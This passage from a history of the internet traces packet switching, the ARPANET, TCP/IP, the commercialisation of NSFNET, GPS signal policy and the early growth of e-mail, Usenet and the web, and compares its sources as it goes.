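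Baran left almost all of his 11 volumes unclassified. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997), he did not mind if the Soviet Union copied the design, since that would make both sides feel safer. RAND proposed building the network in 1965 and the Air Force agreed, although AT&T thought it couldn't be done. But the Defense Communications Agency would have built it, and Baran doubted that the agency was competent. He thought a botched attempt would discredit the idea for years, and the project ended there.

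In 1965 Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, proposed a national data network for commercial users, and he later gave packets their name. Abbate (2001), in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*, treats his idea as independent of Baran's. Leslie (2013), in *Competing Histories of Technology*, prefers to call the research collaborative, but also reports that Davies heard about Baran's proposal only the year after making his own. Collaboration therefore describes the later exchanges better than the invention. Many accounts also include Leonard Kleinrock of MIT, whose doctoral work in the early 1960s supplied mathematics for queues of messages in a network but had less to do with dividing messages into packets.

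Davies never got his national network, only a network with one switch inside his own laboratory. Mowery and Simcoe, in *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, attribute this to a shortage of money, little help from the public telephone authority, and a government reorganisation of the British computer industry that led to the cancellation of the minicomputer his team had planned to use. They conclude that the United States had no head start in the idea itself, and that the ARPANET stood out because of its generous funding, its size and the variety of institutions on it.

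Baran and Davies had both described packet switching before ARPA had a contractor, so DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025) is wrong to attribute the idea to engineering problems that came up as the ARPANET grew.

### The ARPANET, from 1966 to 1972

Robert Taylor, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1966, had three terminals in a room next to his own. Each connected to a different ARPA-funded computer, with its own commands and login procedure. He wanted one network that would reach them all. He also wanted to save money, because every research group was asking ARPA for an expensive computer of its own.

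In the best-known version of the story, Taylor walked into Herzfeld's office and came out twenty minutes later with a million dollars. Herzfeld says that Taylor "cuts the story short" and that he himself had already heard about the idea. Herzfeld could find the money because an ARPA director could always end less exciting work.

Taylor wanted Larry Roberts, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to run the project, but Roberts refused. The Defense Department provided 51 percent of the laboratory's funding, so Taylor asked Herzfeld to ring its director. Roberts was working at the Pentagon by January 1967. He then used ARPA's funding to press the universities to join the network. Most of the grant holders did not want strangers on their computers, but Roberts told them that ARPA would buy no new machines until they had used up what the network offered. ARPA gave its researchers great freedom to choose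 what they studied but very little choice about joining. Russell reports that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, fought the plan but later welcomed the network because their groups could copy each other's papers.

Two suggestions in 1967 settled the design. Wesley Clark, a computer designer, proposed putting a small standard computer at each site to handle the network, so that sites would not have to write routing software for many kinds of machine. These computers became the Interface Message Processors. At a conference that autumn, Roberts presented his plan and one of Davies's colleagues presented the British design. Roberts read Baran's reports that year, and recalled that "suddenly I learned how to route packets".

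ARPA did write a specification and invite bids for the switches. Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a small consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the request in 1968 and told his boss that he couldn't see why anyone would want such a thing. BBN bid anyway, and ARPA chose the firm in December 1968. Work formally began in January 1969, so histories date the contract to either month.

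The ARPANET therefore combined both kinds of military funding. BBN had a contract to deliver machines, while grants supported the people who would connect to them. ARPA did not specify how the research computers should communicate once the switches worked, and graduate students at the sites largely worked this out among themselves. One of them, Steve Crocker of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), started a series of open memos called Requests for Comments in 1969. Internet engineers still publish their standards in that series.

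BBN delivered the first switch to UCLA in September 1969. On 29 October a UCLA student tried to log in to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute, but the computer crashed after receiving the first two letters. By the end of the year the network also reached the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the University of Utah.

For two years hardly anyone used the ARPANET. In the autumn of 1971 it carried about 2 percent of the traffic it could have handled, according to *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, a comparison of the main histories from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. ARPA then demonstrated the network publicly at a conference in Washington in October 1972. It put a switch in the hotel so that visitors could try programs on distant computers, including an air traffic control system, and steer a small robot on the other side of the country. In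 this period a new computer joined the network about every 20 days.

Researchers made little use of the ARPANET for the purpose Taylor had intended. They used it mostly to exchange data and messages, including e-mail. Abbate points out that computers were getting cheaper so fast that, within a few years, ARPA might have spent less by buying the extra machines.

### Did ARPA build it to survive a nuclear war?

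ARPA began the ARPANET project as a way to share research computers, four years after it set up its computing office. Popular accounts often say the network was meant to survive an attack. Living Internet, for example, says ARPA set up the office in 1962 with orders to build a survivable network linking military headquarters. That was roughly Baran's aim, but he worked at a different organisation and his network was never built. Roberts later denied that the ARPANET had anything to do with nuclear war, and Leslie adds that it ran on ordinary leased telephone lines, which would not have withstood an attack. The first sites are better evidence of its purpose, since they were three universities and a research institute.

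Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon went too far in their popular history, *Where Wizards Stay Up Late*, when they wrote that the network never had any connection with supporting or surviving war. Herzfeld, who approved the money, told DARPA he did so because the network would help military command and control in the long run and would help scientists do better science. Lukasik says that by 1967 he had linked packet networks in his own mind with keeping control of nuclear forces after an attack. He came to ARPA only in April 1966, to run its nuclear test detection programme, and wrote his account almost fifty years later, so it is weak evidence about why the project started, though better evidence about why ARPA kept paying for it under him.

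Congress also barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, through an amendment sponsored by Senator Mike Mansfield, who opposed the Vietnam War. Congress first passed it in late 1969, in the defence authorisation for fiscal year 1970, and tightened the limits on ARPA in 1973. Russell dates the amendment to 1970, Greenstein to 1973, and Herzfeld to around 1968. BBN had already delivered its first switches when the amendment first passed, so the amendment cannot explain why ARPA began the network.

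The amendment did affect later research. ARPA's managers justified further work on packet switching by its value to commanders who increasingly relied on computers, and they moved towards networks that could work in the field. Herzfeld thought the amendment a mistake because it assumed that officials could tell in advance which research would matter to defence. The ARPANET partly supports his view, since it proved useful to the military even though the office that paid for it had worked, in Blue's words, with "no concern with relevance".

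### Joining unlike networks

Robert Kahn, who had worked on the ARPANET at BBN, moved to ARPA in 1972 and started a project to connect moving vehicles by packet radio. ARPA also experimented with sending packets over satellite links, and by 1973 its researchers had four packet-switching technologies. These networks handled packets of different sizes at different speeds, and some lost far more packets than others. The ARPANET's switches checked each packet at every step and delivered complete messages in order. A radio network could not do that when a truck lost its signal in a tunnel.

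Translating directly between each pair of networks would have become impractical as their number grew, since four networks need six translators and twenty need 190. With one common set of rules, each network only has to carry packets that follow it. Kahn and Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford University, worked out such rules in 1973 and published them in May 1974. Computers called gateways (now routers) pass packets from one network to the next without changes to the networks themselves.

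The rules now come in two parts. The Internet Protocol, or IP, gives every computer an address and defines the header that every packet carries. A router reads the destination address, picks the next step and sends the packet on. IP does not guarantee reliable delivery, so packets may get lost, arrive twice or arrive in the wrong order.

The Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP, runs only on the two computers at the ends and repairs the damage. Suppose the message about the repair team travels over a radio network that loses packet 2. The receiving computer gets packet 1 and replies that it needs character 10 next. When packet 3 arrives, the receiver still needs character 10, so it repeats its reply. If no reply confirms packet 2 within a set time, the sender transmits it again. The receiver then has all 27 characters and asks for character 28. TCP also checks for damaged data and slows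 down a sender that is getting ahead of the receiver.

Much of this division of labour came from France. Louis Pouzin designed the CYCLADES network to link databases in different parts of the French government, and first demonstrated it in 1972. Its switches sent each packet independently, as what Pouzin called a datagram, and left the computers at each end to detect losses and put the packets back in order. The ARPANET did that work inside the network. Cerf chaired an international working group that formed at the ARPANET's 1972 demonstration, and Davies and Pouzin both commented on his paper with Kahn before it was published. CYCLADES lost its funding later in the 1970s.

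Cerf and Kahn's original TCP both addressed packets and resent lost ones. Researchers found that this worked badly for live speech, because listeners tolerate a missing fragment of sound better than a pause while the network resends it. In 1978 the designers separated IP from TCP, so that speech programs could use the addressing without the resending. The Defense Department adopted the protocols as its standard in 1980, and the ARPANET switched to them on 1 January 1983. The department also published the specifications for anyone to use, which Mowery and Simcoe list among the main reasons the protocols were adopted so quickly.

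### Why the network stayed simple

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark of MIT gave the general reasoning in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which they presented in 1981 and published in full in 1984. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, a program may garble it, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these problems, so the receiving computer must still check the copy against the original and ask for another if they differ. That check also catches the network's errors, so the network doesn't need to be perfect.

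"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes what happened at MIT when people skipped the final check on their files. The network tested every packet as it crossed each line, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million as it copied data within its own memory, and the tests did not cover that memory. Over time the fault corrupted part of an operating system's source code, and its owners had to correct it by hand from old printed listings.

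The argument allows exceptions that improve speed. If a packet must cross ten links and each link loses one packet in ten, only 35 percent get through, so it helps to resend lost packets on each link. If each link loses one in a thousand, 99 percent get through, and resending lost packets between the endpoints is enough.

Many telephone companies disagreed with this approach. European carriers backed a rival standard, X.25, in which the network guaranteed delivery in order. This suited companies that sold a reliable service and wanted control over it. But everyone on such a network gets the guarantee and its delays, including people sending speech.

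Keeping the network simple also made it easy for outsiders to add new uses. IP routers treat all packets alike, whatever they contain, so someone with an idea for a new service can write a program for the computers at both ends without changing the equipment in between. On the telephone network of the time, a new service usually required new equipment or software in the exchanges, which only the telephone company could install.

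The military had its own reason for wanting the same design. In a 1988 paper on the internet's design goals, Clark explained that the most important goal, after connecting existing networks, was to keep communication going when networks or gateways failed. The designers therefore kept the record of each conversation in the computers at the ends, where the loss of a gateway could not destroy it. Gateways that kept no such records could also pass data along regardless of its purpose, so much the same choice left the internet open to uses the designers hadn't thought of.

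The design had disadvantages as well. The lowest priority on Clark's list was accounting for who used the network, and abuse on the internet is still hard to trace. The internet also relies on the computers at its edges to avoid overloading it. In October 1986 so many of them were resending lost packets at once that the speed between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, worked out how TCP should slow down when packets go missing. The remedy required new software on the computers at the edges but no changes to the network's switches.

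## How the restricted network was opened to everyone

The internet's simple design let anyone with a connection add a new use. Through the 1970s, however, the Defense Department decided who got a connection, and Greenstein puts this first among the mistakes other funders should avoid. Limiting who could experiment with the network also limited which uses anyone could discover.

Officially, the ARPANET carried only US government business. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, report that in 1979 the country had 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of the network's 61 sites were at those universities. ARPA's managers saw part of the problem and let BBN, which ran the network, start a separate company, Telenet, which opened a similar service to commercial customers in 1975.

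### Networks for people without access

Between 1979 and 1981 researchers and students, many of them without ARPANET access, started three other networks. Graduate students in North Carolina created Usenet, whose computers ran Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and exchanged messages over ordinary telephone lines. BITNET linked IBM machines, mostly at universities, and put no restrictions on membership. CSNET served computer science departments whether or not they worked for the military. The NSF paid to start it, and it then ran on members' fees of up to $5,000 a year for a university and $30,000 for a company's laboratory.

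BITNET and Usenet are good evidence that demand for networking reached well beyond ARPA's contractors, but they were limited substitutes for the ARPANET. They passed messages from one computer to the next, so a user could send mail or a file but could not work directly on a distant machine. People outside the ARPANET could try out new uses for messages, but not programs that needed a live connection.

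### TCP/IP and the split with the military

ARPA's own research money helped outsiders get in. From 1980 it paid a group at the University of California, Berkeley, to improve Unix, and the group built TCP/IP into the version it released in 1983. Universities could get this version for a nominal sum because AT&T, which a 1956 antitrust settlement kept out of the computer business, licensed Unix cheaply. A department that installed it had the internet's protocols even if ARPA would not let it connect. According to Kesan and Shah, the spread of TCP/IP eventually forced IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation to support it too.

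The change was compulsory on the ARPANET itself. ARPA's managers blocked the old protocol for a day or two at a time in 1982 as a warning before the final switch in January 1983.

Later that year the Defense Department split the network in two. Of its 113 sites, 68 moved to MILNET, a new network for unclassified military traffic, and the other 45 stayed on the ARPANET for research. Gateways still passed e-mail between them. ARPA had worried that civilian users would make its network less secure, and after the split those users no longer shared a network with the military's operational sites.

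### The National Science Foundation takes over

The NSF wanted researchers all over the country to be able to use the supercomputers it was paying for. It first tried to use the ARPANET, giving ARPA $4 million in 1985 to connect 40 campuses. The Defense Communications Agency, which operated the ARPANET, took until 1990 to install all the equipment, according to Steve Wolff, who later ran the foundation's networking division. By then ARPA was closing the network, and technicians installed and removed some of the switches in the same week, he says in Merit Network's final report, *NSFNET* (1995).

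Meanwhile the foundation had built its own network, NSFNET. Dennis Jennings, whom it hired from University College Dublin in 1985, chose TCP/IP and decided that the network should serve researchers in general, not only supercomputer users. A national backbone would connect regional networks, which would connect the campuses. Greenstein dates ARPA's handover to 1985, but NSFNET replaced the ARPANET over five years.

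From 1985, the foundation also required any university that took its money for a connection to use TCP/IP and give access to all qualified users on campus, as Mowery and Simcoe report. Until then, a connected university often had only one department on the network. The requirement probably did more than the change of agency to widen the range of people who could experiment.

The first backbone, which opened in 1986, soon had more traffic than it could carry, and the foundation invited bids for a faster one. The three serious bids were for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. The foundation chose the cheapest, a joint bid from Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The price was low because IBM, MCI and the state of Michigan were contributing equipment, lines and cash. The new backbone opened in July 1988, and traffic doubled within a month.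 The number of networks connected to it rose from 217 that July to more than 50,000 in April 1995, doubling about every ten months.

### The ban on commercial traffic

The foundation also restricted its backbone, with an acceptable-use policy that required traffic to support research or education. Lexis, a legal database, could use the backbone to serve law students but not Apple's legal department.

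This ban had two opposite effects on private investment. The backbone was free to the networks that used it, so universities, the largest group of customers, had no reason to pay a private company for the same service. Kahin's (1990) account of a Harvard workshop, *Commercialization of the Internet Summary Report*, concludes that this held back private backbones. But the free backbone could not take ordinary business traffic, so private providers had that market to themselves. In 1989 two founders of New York's regional network set up a company, PSI, because a nonprofit organisation could not raise venture capital. In February 1991 PSI and two other providers agreed to exchange traffic directly at what they called the Commercial Internet Exchange, which let business traffic pass between their customers without using the foundation's backbone.

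The companies running the government's backbone wanted this business as well. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to operate the backbone. ANS also sold commercial connections over the same lines. Rivals complained that it was using a public subsidy to compete with them, and Congress held hearings in March 1992. Kesan and Shah call the arrangement a backroom deal. Merit, which was a party to the dispute, defends it in its *NSFNET* report, arguing that commercial fees would pay for a better network for universities.

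Sources give different dates for the end of the ban on commercial traffic. Mowery and Simcoe say 1991, but NSFNET's June 1992 policy still allowed only open research and education. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls significant changes in both years. He says that after the 1991 change, his colleagues at a regional network in New England stopped asking new customers what research they planned to do. In October 1992 Congress passed a law allowing other traffic if it would make the network more useful for research and education. The ban ended gradually over about two years, and providers stopped applying it before the written policy changed.

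### From one backbone to several

Wolff distinguished commercialisation (letting businesses use the network and sell services on it) from privatisation (ending the government's role in providing or subsidising it). Privatisation needed a technical change first. The Exterior Gateway Protocol, the internet's original method of exchanging routes between networks, assumed a single central backbone. If several backbones had connected in a ring, out-of-date routes could have sent packets round in circles.

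Engineers from Cisco and IBM sketched a replacement, the Border Gateway Protocol, on a napkin outside a standards meeting. Each route announcement lists the networks the route passes through. Suppose backbone A can reach a campus and announces the route to backbone B, which passes it on to backbone C. If C then offers the route to A, the list reads "C, B, A, campus", and A discards the route because the list already includes A. The protocol needs no central network, and each operator can choose among the routes it receives, for example by reaching business customers over a private backbone. NSFNET was the first network to use the protocol in regular operation.

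Abbate (2010), in *Privatizing the Internet*, describes the conflicting demands the foundation had to weigh. Scientists wanted to keep the network academic, Al Gore and other politicians hoped for a wider one for research and education, and companies wanted to sell services. The foundation eventually planned to replace its single backbone with competing commercial ones that would meet at four public exchange points. A draft in June 1992 drew more than 240 pages of comments from industry groups, many of them worried that a few firms would get everything. In February 1994 the foundation chose telephone companies to run the exchange points near New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. The regional networks were supposed to move to commercial backbones by that October. None met the deadline, but all had moved by 30 April 1995, when the foundation shut down its backbone.

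Kesan and Shah favour privatisation but think the foundation handled it badly. The foundation did not require backbone companies to connect with one another on equal terms, so the largest could refuse newcomers or charge them more. Competition was much stronger among the companies that sold access to homes and offices. Mowery and Simcoe count about 3,800 of these in the United States in 1996 and more than 6,000 in 1998, and a few hundred customers were enough to keep one in business. The backbone companies' market power may have raised prices, but it did not keep people with new ideas off the network.

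Greenstein calls the transition late because the network already had most of the features that would make it valuable, and early because almost nobody had experimented with using it for commerce. Wolff and his colleagues therefore could not forecast what businesses would want from it. In Greenstein's view, the transfer also depended on officials who saw the opportunity and worked for years to bring it about.

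### What it cost

The NSF spent about $200 million on the internet between 1985 and 1995, including $57.9 million on the backbone that Merit ran, but it paid for only part of the network. According to Kahin, it covered less than $3 million of the backbone's roughly $10 million annual cost in 1990. Kesan and Shah cite an estimate that other public bodies, including state governments and state universities, probably spent more than $2 billion on networking in the NSFNET years.

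Nobody knows how much ARPA spent on the internet. Its computing office funded the network alongside many other projects, and Greenstein knows of no historian who has made a precise estimate. The office's total budget is also uncertain. Greenstein puts it at no more than about $500 million from 1963 to 1986, while Mowery and Simcoe give an average of $70 million a year from 1964 to 1980, or about $1.2 billion in 1987 dollars. Inflation accounts for much of the difference. Either figure is only an upper limit on ARPA's spending on the internet, and neither includes what universities spent on their own computers.

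### X.25, OSI and Minitel

The internet's success was uncertain in the 1980s. Haigh, Russell and Dutton (2015) observe in *Histories of the Internet* that most histories of the internet stay close to its creators' viewpoint, and that other technologies overshadowed it for much of its development. Abbate describes computer makers and telephone carriers competing to sell networks in the 1970s and 1980s, with none able to dominate.

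Long before the internet, any business could buy a connection to a public network running X.25, the telephone carriers' standard, and no policy restricted what the business sent. If only a ban on commerce had held back new uses, more of them should have appeared on these networks than on NSFNET. But customers mostly used the networks to reach a known computer from a distant terminal. The carriers usually charged by time and data volume, which made casual experiments expensive, whereas a researcher on NSFNET paid nothing extra to try something.

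In the late 1970s, the International Organization for Standardization began writing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of network protocols that any manufacturer could use. OSI had strong official backing, even from the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI products when they bought network equipment. But the committees wrote detailed specifications before much working software existed, so outsiders who wanted to build on OSI had too little to start from, while TCP/IP already came with Berkeley's Unix. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits TCP/IP's success partly to start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com, which sold equipment to large organisations that needed to connect their computers immediately.

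France's Minitel, which opened in 1981, was the most popular of the three. The state telephone company lent customers small terminals for free, and millions of households used them to look up telephone numbers, book trains, bank and find dates. Outside firms could offer services only under contract to the telephone company, which collected the fees. Mowery and Simcoe conclude that Minitel's proprietary design made new applications harder to develop than on the internet. The terminals also could not run new programs, so users could not try out their own ideas at home.

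| Network | Who could connect | Who could offer a new service |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | ARPA's contractors and other approved sites | Any site, for official business |
| NSFNET | Universities, other researchers and their partners | Any site, for research or education |
| Public X.25 networks | Any paying customer | Any customer, at the carrier's rates |
| Minitel | Telephone customers in France | Firms with a contract from the telephone company |
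| Commercial internet | Any paying customer | Any customer |

### Why the United States led

Britain and France had packet networks nearly as early as the United States, so Mowery and Simcoe use national conditions to explain the American lead. They emphasise the scale of public research money, antitrust and telephone regulation, the large number of computers already in use, and venture capital.

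Research funding explains the early cases well. Davies's British network and Pouzin's CYCLADES were short of money, while US federal spending on computer science research rose from $180 million in 1976 to $960 million in 1995, in 1995 dollars. But Minitel was well funded and still failed to spread abroad. Mowery and Simcoe answer that American programmes were "technology-neutral", meaning that they avoided backing a particular design too early. This is only partly true, because the NSF required TCP/IP on every campus it connected. The NSF had an advantage over Minitel's sponsors because it had picked a protocol that others could build on freely.

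Regulation helped in two ways. The 1956 settlement and later rulings kept AT&T from dominating computer networks. Regulators also kept local telephone calls at a flat rate, so a household could stay online all evening without adding to its phone bill, and they exempted internet providers from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also had unmetered local calls and, like the United States, many internet computers per person. But by the late 1990s some Nordic countries had more per person than the United States. Finland's many competing telephone companies may explain its place among them, and competition seems to have mattered at least as much as flat rates.

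Information technology and software grew from 24 percent of American private fixed investment in 1970 to more than 40 percent in the 1990s. Many office computers were already on local networks, so joining the internet meant little more than linking those networks and installing TCP/IP. France had millions of Minitel terminals in homes, but nobody could reprogram them. The American advantage therefore came from having many general-purpose computers, not just many screens.

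Venture capital came too late to explain the network's early growth. US funds made 657 investments in information technology in 1995, worth $3.3 billion, and more than 1,600 in 1999, worth over $20 billion. By then the network had been open to business for years, and 16 other countries had connected to NSFNET in 1988 and 1989 alone. But venture capital helps explain why American firms were the first to build large businesses on the internet.

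A comparison within the United States suggests that openness itself had an effect. CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online sold online services over their own closed networks. They were slow to offer unrestricted internet access because they thought it would make those services less valuable. As the number of internet users grew, they had to add internet e-mail and then web browsing to keep their customers. National conditions cannot explain this, because the closed services operated under the same telephone rules and sold to owners of the same computers.

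### Satellite navigation

The US government removed one restriction on the Global Positioning System (GPS) on a single day. The Defense Department launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver works out where it is by comparing how long signals from at least four satellites take to arrive. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors cause large errors in position.

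The satellites sent an encrypted signal for the military and a simpler one that anyone could receive. The civilian signal was accurate to within about 30 metres, which was better than its designers had expected. The department did not want enemies to have such accuracy, so from 1990 it deliberately varied the satellites' clocks. Military receivers could correct for this, but a civilian position could be off by as much as 100 metres. Anyone could build receivers and invent uses for them, but those uses had to tolerate such errors.

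People found ways around the restriction, as they had with the ARPANET. A receiver at a precisely known spot can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to others nearby. Surveyors and shipping companies used this method, and the US Coast Guard built a chain of correction stations along the coasts, so one part of the government was paying to correct an error that another part had added. The military itself stopped adding the error during the 1991 Gulf War, when it had too few military receivers and troops were using civilian ones.

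President Clinton ended the interference with the civilian GPS signal on the night of 1 May 2000, after the military had shown that it could block the signal in a particular region instead. Typical errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres, so drivers' navigation devices could usually show which of two nearby roads a car was on. Two days later Dave Ulmer, a computer consultant, hid a bucket of small prizes in the woods in Oregon and posted its coordinates on Usenet. Other people found it within days and hid their own, and the game became known as geocaching.

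Most of the economic gain came only after 2010, a decade after the signal improved. By then mobile phones had cheap receivers, maps and data connections. Surveyors were already using corrections to get accurate positions before 2000, so the change that year mattered most for consumer products, whose buyers would not have paid for correction equipment. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal, so firms no longer had to plan for the interference returning.

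## What users and hobbyists built

Geocaching and network e-mail both began when someone who already had access to GPS or ARPA's network tried an idea that took little effort, and other people adopted it because they liked it. The Defense Department had not planned for geocaching, nor had ARPA built its network for e-mail. Usenet, the World Wide Web and the personal computer spread in much the same way. The people who built them started from everyday needs that nobody had planned for, as von Hippel's work would suggest.

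### Who wrote e-mail

The ARPANET's planners considered mail but attached little importance to it. The 1967 plan listed a message service as one of five reasons for a network, along with sharing computing load, data and programs and logging in to distant machines (Feinler and Vittal 2022, *Email Innovation Timeline*). *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy 1996) therefore goes too far in claiming that mail never entered the early plans. But Larry Roberts, who drew up the plan, added that messages were "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". When ARPA's planners estimated future traffic, they started from researchers borrowing time on one another's machines, according to *The ARPA Network*.

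Electronic mail is older than the ARPANET. Some large computers of the 1960s served many people at once through terminals, and from 1965 users of one at MIT could leave messages for each other. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at BBN, combined two programs. SNDMSG added a typed message to the end of the recipient's mailbox, which was a file on the same computer, and CPYNET copied files between computers over the ARPANET. The new version of SNDMSG could add a message to a mailbox file on a distant machine. To identify that machine in the address, Tomlinson put the @ sign between the user's name and the computer's.

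Ray Tomlinson sent his first network email to himself and later forgot what it said. In an undated interview with Datamation, he called the program "a neat thing to try out" and said it took four to six hours of work over a week or two. Writing it was not part of his job. Gizmodo's *The Defense Department Got Mad at Darpa For Creating Email* (2016) repeats a story that he showed the program to a colleague, Jerry Burchfiel, who replied, "Don't tell anyone!"

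The program spread quickly because many sites had a PDP-10, the computer for which BBN had written TENEX, the operating system SNDMSG ran on. Hardy counts PDP-10s at nine of the 24 sites planned for March 1972. The other sites needed a common method of sending messages. Dick Watson of the Stanford Research Institute had proposed one in July 1971, but he assumed that a teletype would print every message, and the discussions produced no result.

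*On the Origins of Internet Mail Species* (Dave Crocker, 1994) describes how mail was added to the ARPANET's file-transfer standard. The standard's editor was trying to finish his draft at MIT one Saturday night when a co-worker suggested adding a couple of commands for mail. The editor added them without consulting the working group, and nobody objected when the draft was circulated. ARPANET mail used those two commands for the next ten years.

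Reading mail was harder than sending it. The original program, READMAIL, printed every message in full, one after another. Roberts, by then head of ARPA's computing office, and Steve Crocker, a manager there, received too much mail to read this way. Over about two years, several people fixed the problem in stages.

| Program | Who wanted or wrote it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| RD | Made for Roberts and Steve Crocker | A list of messages by subject and date, so that users could pick which to read |
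| NRD | Barry Wessler of ARPA | Deleting chosen messages |
| WRD, later BANANARD | Marty Yonke | Reading and sending in one program, with built-in help |
| MSG | John Vittal | Forwarding, and a reply command that filled in the address |

Each programmer built on the previous one's work. RD was a practical fix, not a research project, according to Living Internet's *Email History*. Dave Crocker (2008), in *The impact from email work done at The Rand Corporation*, credits MSG with the first reply command and says that TENEX users had moved to it by 1975. Feinler and Vittal call MSG the first modern e-mail application. Vittal wrote MSG, so he is not a neutral judge, but every mail program since has had "reply" and "forward".

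More than fifty people made important contributions to the standard design in the 1970s and 1980s, by Greenstein's count. Not all of their ideas lasted. The 1977 standard for message formats let senders list each computer a message should pass through, a feature that Dave Crocker, who worked on the standard, says was never useful. The standard also let senders give a separate address for replies, which people still do. Its editors kept the format most sites already used so that existing programs would keep working. In 1982 a new standard, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, replaced the Saturday-night commands, which sent a separate copy of a message to each recipient and were becoming inadequate for mailing lists.

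Hardy quotes a 1978 account of why people preferred email to letters and telephone calls. J. C. R. Licklider, who had founded ARPA's computing office, and Albert Vezza wrote that people could type tersely and make mistakes, even to a superior, without giving offence. They added that email let people skip small talk, left a record, and did not require both parties to be free at the same time. Licklider's 1960 paper on working with computers had not mentioned messages between people.

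### How much of the traffic was mail?

Many histories say that email made up three-quarters of ARPANET traffic by 1973 or 1974. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media gives 1973. Gizmodo reports that ARPA asked the MITRE Corporation to study the network's use in 1974, and that MITRE found about 75 percent of packets carried email. The historian Thomas Haigh tried to trace the figure in 2020, in a mailing-list exchange titled *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*, but nobody could produce the study. The search led back only as far as a 2011 article by Lukasik, who was ARPA's director when the study was reportedly done.

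People who worked on the network have different memories of how much of its traffic was mail. In *questions on arpanet* (2004), Dave Crocker recalled hearing that Telnet, the program for using a distant computer, dominated traffic through the 1970s. Craig Partridge, of BBN, believed the 75 percent figure but could not recall how anyone had collected it. *AOL in perspective* (Cerf, 2025) quotes Jack Haverty, who also puts Telnet and file transfer first, and mail "a bit later". Haigh heard from Crocker, Cerf and Dan Lynch that mail probably made up most of the bytes by the end of 1973, but possibly not most of the packets.

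That distinction may explain the disagreement. Telnet often sent each keystroke in its own packet, so 1,000 typed characters could take 1,000 packets, while a 1,000-character mail message needed only about eight. If people sent nine such messages for every 1,000 characters they typed over Telnet, mail would be 90 percent of the characters but about 7 percent of the packets. Mail also travelled by file-transfer commands, and the published traffic statistics did not count it separately. The 75 percent figure is therefore unreliable, although nobody in these exchanges doubts that mail caught on fast.

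Email caught on inside ARPA too. By the autumn of 1973, within two years of its invention, Lukasik had most of his office directors and programme managers using it. He told Gizmodo that Defense Department auditors then reprimanded ARPA for building a communication system, which was the Defense Communications Agency's responsibility. Robert Kahn later said that ARPA "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail". The agency had more important goals, and the telephone seemed good enough for people who wanted to talk.

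### Usenet and bulletin boards

Students outside the ARPANET started Usenet. Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis of Duke University and their friends at nearby schools offered it to other Unix users as "a poor man's ARPANET". Anyone at a connected site could read the postings and add to them. Usenet grew from three sites in 1979 to 11,000 in 1988, doubling about every nine months. By then people were posting about 1,800 articles a day.

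In 1981 a graduate student at Berkeley linked Usenet to the ARPANET. At first the link carried messages only from the ARPANET to Usenet, so Usenet's readers could follow discussions on a network they could not join. ARPA had its own mailing lists, but it had no plan for public forums on any subject readers wanted to discuss. By the 1990s Usenet had thousands of such forums, on subjects ranging from alien visitations to Zoroastrianism.

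In early 1978 two Chicago hobbyists, Ward Christensen and Randy Suess, made a bulletin board by connecting a home-built computer to a telephone line. Callers could leave notes for one another, one caller at a time. Others set up their own boards, and some began to charge. The owners used ordinary telephone lines and needed nobody's permission to connect. Greenstein calls bulletin boards the closest commercial forerunner of the internet and says they earned several hundred million dollars before the internet replaced them.

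### The web, Mosaic and Apache

The World Wide Web began as a way to keep track of information at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN had thousands of visiting physicists with incompatible computers, and people who left took their knowledge of where to find things with them. In March 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer there, proposed linking documents across machines. His manager wrote "vague but exciting" on the proposal and let him continue.

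By the end of 1990 Berners-Lee had a working system in which every document had an address, a simple protocol let one computer request a document from another, and a common format marked headings and links. Everything ran on the computers at the ends of the network, so he didn't have to ask the network's operators for anything. He announced the web on Usenet in August 1991.

The web's main rival at first was Gopher, a menu-based system from the University of Minnesota. In early 1993 the university announced that it would charge some users for the Gopher server software, and many developers turned away from it. That April, CERN put the web's basic software in the public domain.

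Most people first saw the web through Mosaic, a browser that Marc Andreessen, a student, and Eric Bina, a staff programmer, wrote at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The NSF funded the centre so that scientists could use supercomputers. Andreessen and Bina released Mosaic in 1993. It displayed pictures on the same page as text and was easy to install, and by the autumn it ran on ordinary office and home computers. Andreessen left in 1994 to help found Netscape, which then released a commercial browser. Greenstein argues that investors and entrepreneurs could see a whole new range of applications even from the academic version.

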